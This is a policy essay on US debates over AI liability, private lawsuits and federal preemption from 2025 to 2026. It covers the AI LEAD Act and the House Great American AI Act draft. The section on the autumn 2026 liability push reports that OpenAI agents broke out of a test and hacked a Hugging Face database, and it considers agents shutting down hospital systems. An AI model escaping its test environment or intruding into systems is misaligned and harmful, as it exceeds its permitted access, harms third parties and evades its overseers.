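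- **Introductions 2599 and 2603** would regulate chatbots and require disclosures. The Chamber feared that they would cover routine customer service tools.
- **Introductions 2600 and 2605** would create a private right of action and pay bounties to whistleblowers. The Chamber opposed both ideas because they might encourage speculative lawsuits without making AI safer.
- **Introductions 2601 and 504** deal with incident reports and deceptive deepfakes. The Chamber supported their aims but wanted more time for companies to verify incidents and narrower rules on deepfakes.

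Tomkowitz also asked whether the city needed its own rules now that New York State had enacted the RAISE Act, which regulates advanced AI models. The Chamber supported emergency planning and protection for employees who report safety concerns in good faith, but it did not support paying them. The bills were still before the Council when Tomkowitz submitted his testimony.

### The case for private suits

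Supporters of private suits argue that attorneys general have too few staff to pursue most violations. Silverman and Appel acknowledge that legislators often propose private rights of action to fill gaps in government enforcement. Goldberg and Hansen respond by citing California's attorney general, who reported in 2021 that 75% of the companies he had sent notices to under the state's privacy law had complied. That figure covers only the companies he contacted, so it doesn't measure how many violations his office never found.

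Government enforcement may also leave victims without compensation, because fines usually go to the state. Silverman and Appel complain that local governments spent opioid settlement money on police cars, phone-hacking equipment and old debts. They use this as an argument against lawsuits by cities, but it is also a reason to let injured people sue for themselves.

Goldberg and Hansen would reply that injured people can already sue. This is fairly convincing for discrimination and fraud, but less so for the suicides and violence that have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) identifies those lawsuits as an immediate legal risk for the industry. If OpenAI and Google persuade the courts that product liability does not cover chatbots, a new statute may be the only way for some families to bring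 a product claim.

The hardest cases involve harm that is real but difficult to measure. Silverman and Appel argue that private suits are a poor way to protect privacy because the harm is usually intangible. Supporters can draw the opposite conclusion, because a fixed sum may be the only payment that would make a suit possible when someone can't put a price on the misuse of their face scan. The sum could still be modest. California's privacy law allows $100 to $750 per person for each data breach, so damages for a breach affecting 10,000 people would total between $1 million and $7.5 million.

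A legislature can also limit private suits to people who have suffered actual harm. Goldberg and Hansen's own examples suggest this works. They write that Congress "largely" fixed abusive securities suits in 1995 by requiring plaintiffs to show a loss, and they credit California's 2004 reform with reducing abuse. Illinois had no harm requirement and, until 2024, did not limit each person to one recovery. Its experience is a strong argument against omitting both limits, but a much weaker one against letting injured people sue under an AI law.

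Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026) report in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* that some laws enacted in 2025 created new private rights of action for alleged AI-related damages, so Goldberg and Hansen's claim that state AI bills with private rights of action have failed is too sweeping. Still, even narrow versions face considerable resistance. In 2024 Vermont's governor vetoed a privacy bill whose private right of action would have lasted two years and applied only to data brokers and companies holding data on at least 100,000 residents. Illinois kept private suits in its biometric law but left them out of its 2026 AI safety law.

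## Federal proposals on AI liability and preemption, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules. If Congress had passed it, the Chamber would have had few state AI bills to fight.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 9 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and well over a hundred other business groups, most of them state and local chambers, wrote to the Senate's leaders in support. They said that states and cities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. They argued that companies selling one product nationwide would have to follow the rules of the states that regulated, so people in other states would also get a more limited product.

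The letter relies on a Chamber report about small businesses for evidence of the cost of lawsuits. A quarter of owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns, and most worried that other states' laws would raise their compliance and litigation costs. These findings show that owners were worried about costs, but they don't show what the costs were. The report also dates from September 2024, before legislators introduced the 1,000 bills.

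The letter does not mention people injured by AI, and it was unclear how the moratorium would have affected their claims. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the moratorium would block wrongful death and product liability suits, because the Supreme Court has treated such suits as a form of regulation. The Chamber and its allies described the moratorium as covering only "AI-specific" rules, which suggests that ordinary tort law would still have applied.

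Preemption proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that experts barely agree on what the phrase means. At a minimum, it describes laws that do not single out AI. Negligence law easily fits that description, but a California statute in force since January 2026 might not. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) explains that the statute stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If a federal law displaced the statute but not tort law, an injured Californian could still sue, and the company could again try the autonomy defence.

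The ambiguity over whether the moratorium covered tort law weakens the Chamber's argument about litigation costs. A moratorium that spared tort law would have prevented few of the suits against chatbot companies, while one that covered it would have given AI companies broad protection from suits by injured people for ten years.

The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Congress dropped a similar provision from its annual defence bill in December, according to Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from more than a hundred advocacy groups, unions and state legislators.

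### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* as S. 2937. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. The national association of plaintiffs' lawyers, child safety groups and one AI company, Bria AI, endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

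The act would treat every AI system as a product. It defines AI systems broadly enough to include static statistical models, so a simple credit-scoring formula might count. Its definition of harm covers injury, property damage, emotional distress, reputational loss and financial loss. Traditional product liability rarely covers purely financial losses.

A developer would be liable if any of the following caused the harm:

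- a careless design
- a careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
- a broken promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when the developer released it, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

Parts of this are familiar to defence lawyers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces some of the text to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses. A plaintiff alleging careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A plaintiff alleging a missing warning would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers would not have to warn of obvious risks, though courts would presume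 that a risk is not obvious to a child.

The fourth ground is the biggest problem for developers. The rule on alternative designs refers only to the first ground, so a plaintiff who cannot show a better design could try the fourth instead. Courts might require an alternative design there too, but the text does not oblige them to.

The act would also largely defeat the self-modification argument in the Institute's 2018 report, because it defines a product's design to include its training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear". If a care robot learned to lift patients dangerously fast, its maker would struggle to argue that the learning was not part of the design. The developer could escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but that term covers only deliberate changes by a deployer that the developer neither authorised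 nor reasonably anticipated.

Deployers, such as hospitals, would be treated much more leniently than developers. A hospital that used an AI system as intended could be dismissed from a suit if the developer was also a defendant and could pay. It would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money.

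Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. Individuals would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and the period would not run while the injured person was a child. They could recover compensation and lawyers' fees, but not the fixed sums per violation that Illinois's biometric law allows.

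The act would supersede state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. It would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

The main differences from what the Institute has published are these:

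| Issue | AI LEAD Act | The Institute's reports |
|---|---|---|
| New right to sue | Yes, for individuals and classes | No new private rights of action for emerging technologies |
| Liability without carelessness | Yes, for unreasonably dangerous defects | Negligence preferred for driverless cars |
| Inadequate warnings | Enough to win | Plaintiffs should also have to prove a product defect |
| Following safety rules | Helps the defendant but does not protect it fully | Protection suggested for companies with a recognised security programme |
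| Terms that limit lawsuits | Void if they waive rights or rule out a forum or procedure | Companies advised to write better arbitration clauses |
| State law | States may go further | States should hold back where federal agencies have acted |

The rule on contract terms would probably void many arbitration clauses for AI products. Class actions would then return and replace some mass arbitration.

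Congress would declare in the act's findings that unpredictable liability harms businesses, especially small ones. The Chamber had made a similar complaint about state laws. But the act would set only a national minimum and let states adopt stricter rules, so companies would not have one set of rules to follow.

### Preemption after the moratorium

On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and told agencies to withhold money from states that regulate AI. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to seek to preempt some state unfair competition law. The order makes exceptions for child safety, data centre construction and states' own purchases of AI.

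The order would not displace ordinary tort claims. An executive order cannot by itself repeal state law, and Leake & Andersson note that this one does not address product liability. Bloomberg Government argued in January 2026 that the order would not keep companies out of court.

In February 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 29 co-signers urged senators not to preempt state AI laws broadly (ARI 2026). The co-signers included the Center for Justice & Democracy and Public Citizen, both critics of the Institute. They compared preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. They argued that Section 230 had let platforms avoid responsibility for foreseeable harm and left families with little recourse, and that Congress was about to repeat the mistake on a larger scale. They also argued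 that states were responding to documented harms, such as deepfakes and workplace surveillance, while Congress had yet to set strong protections.

How closely a preemption bill resembles Section 230 depends on what it blocks. Section 230 stops many lawsuits, including ordinary tort suits. A law that blocked only state AI statutes would leave those suits available, so it would be a much weaker shield. But people would lose rules meant to prevent harm before anyone needs to sue.

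The comparison is stronger for the framework the White House published in March 2026, which asked Congress to limit the penalties states impose on AI developers when other people use their models unlawfully. The law firm Proskauer (2026) observes that this differs legally from Section 230 but serves a similar purpose, because it separates the developer from the wrongdoer. The framework stops short of full immunity, but if Congress counted damages as penalties, the limit could help OpenAI in suits like those over the Florida State University shooting.

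In the framework's passage on child safety, the White House also warned Congress against "open-ended liability" that could cause "excessive litigation", language similar to the Institute's. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from the same month was more protective of tort law. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it expressly named common law as an example of the generally applicable law it would preserve. This wording would have avoided much of the argument over the moratorium.

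### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits at least twice a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. These requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

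The draft would preserve common law remedies, "including product liability claims", and state laws on how companies deploy AI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). New chatbot laws in Washington and Oregon, which let people sue for actual damages, would probably survive too, because they regulate the companies that offer chatbots to the public.

The Check My Ads letter argued that regulation of AI development could not be kept separate from regulation of deployment. If a state requires that a chatbot never help anyone build a biological weapon, the developer has to comply mainly by training the model differently. Companies could then argue that almost any state AI law regulates development. Even if courts would reject that argument, an attorney general with a small budget might decide not to bring a case.

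This is a serious objection to the draft's effect on state statutes. It has less force against tort suits, because a court could not easily treat a design claim as forbidden regulation when the law itself preserved product liability. That protection would need to be in the statute, because a claim that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT to respond differently to a suicidal user is a claim about development.

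The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups, civil society and unions opposed the draft. ArentFox Schiff wrote that many observers did not expect it to leave committee. The Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft.

### The liability push of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the debate had shifted from state laws to AI agents that act without permission. OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and hacked into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management. He said AI labs had asked for protection from liability and that the government would refuse, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

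Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. This sounds similar to the Institute's first principle, but Bessent put more emphasis on deterrence. He wanted the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful, an effect that the Institute's cost studies leave out. His position is also hard to reconcile with the March framework, which would have limited developers' liability for what other people do with their models.

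Members of Congress doubted that existing law was enough:

- On 30 September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
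- On 7 October a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. This was apparently Trahan's draft, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes as holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

If an airline's AI agent broke into a supplier's computers, the supplier would need to show under the Hawley and Murphy proposal that the developer had not set reasonable limits, while under Trahan's the developer could be liable even if its precautions were excellent. The Hawley and Murphy proposal is closer to the fault-based liability that the Institute prefers, though it would still be a new basis for liability.

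Neither the Institute nor Waguespack appears to have responded publicly to any of these proposals, or to Bessent's and Sacks's arguments.

The experts quoted in Eastland (2026), *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, gave reasons to doubt that existing law is ready. Few precedents address how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business using its model. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that nobody might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

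### Insurance

Insurers are already avoiding some AI risk. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) warns that their withdrawal could hold back the use of AI and proposes four policies to build a working insurance market. EconoFact (2026) lists unanswered questions in AI lawsuits, including who is responsible for a system and what insurers should cover.

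Unclear liability probably explains part of the retreat, since an insurer cannot easily price a policy without knowing when its customer will have to pay. But insurers might avoid AI risks even if the law were clear, because AI has a short history of claims and one flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

The retreat therefore does not show that liability is too broad. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that insurance complements clear tort liability and cannot replace it. A clear rule can be insurable even if it is strict. For example, workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault, and insurers have sold it for a century. Refusing new legislation, however, leaves courts to settle the rules case by case, which could take years.

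The gap would matter most to the small businesses that the Chamber emphasises. Under the AI LEAD Act, a small company could have to pay in place of a bankrupt developer, and it might have no insurance to cover the payment.

### Can existing law be enough and also too much?

The Institute calls traditional liability law adequate for most claims but also wants to narrow it, for example by limiting public nuisance suits. These positions are consistent, because a law can give injured people enough ways to sue and also allow suits that do no good.

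When business groups oppose new legal claims on the ground that existing law is adequate, their argument holds only while the existing claims remain available. For example, a family suing over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide is told that it needs no new statute because it can bring a product liability claim. But if OpenAI's argument that chatbots are not products and the Institute's proposal on warnings both succeed, product liability offers the family very little.

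The best reply is that the family could still sue for negligence and public officials could still enforce consumer protection and safety laws. On this view, legislators should refuse new causes of action, especially those that need no proof of fault or harm, and leave other laws alone. This position is coherent and fits much of what the Institute has published. It fits less well with the Chamber's support for the moratorium, which would also have suspended state AI laws that only public officials enforce.

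Donald Hawthorne, however, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm other people. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still shuts down a hospital's computers, a negligence suit should fail and the hospital bears the loss. The Institute's 2018 report treated leaving some losses with the victim as an acceptable option. Someone who accepts that result can consistently call existing law adequate, but should be open about it with the people who would bear the losses.
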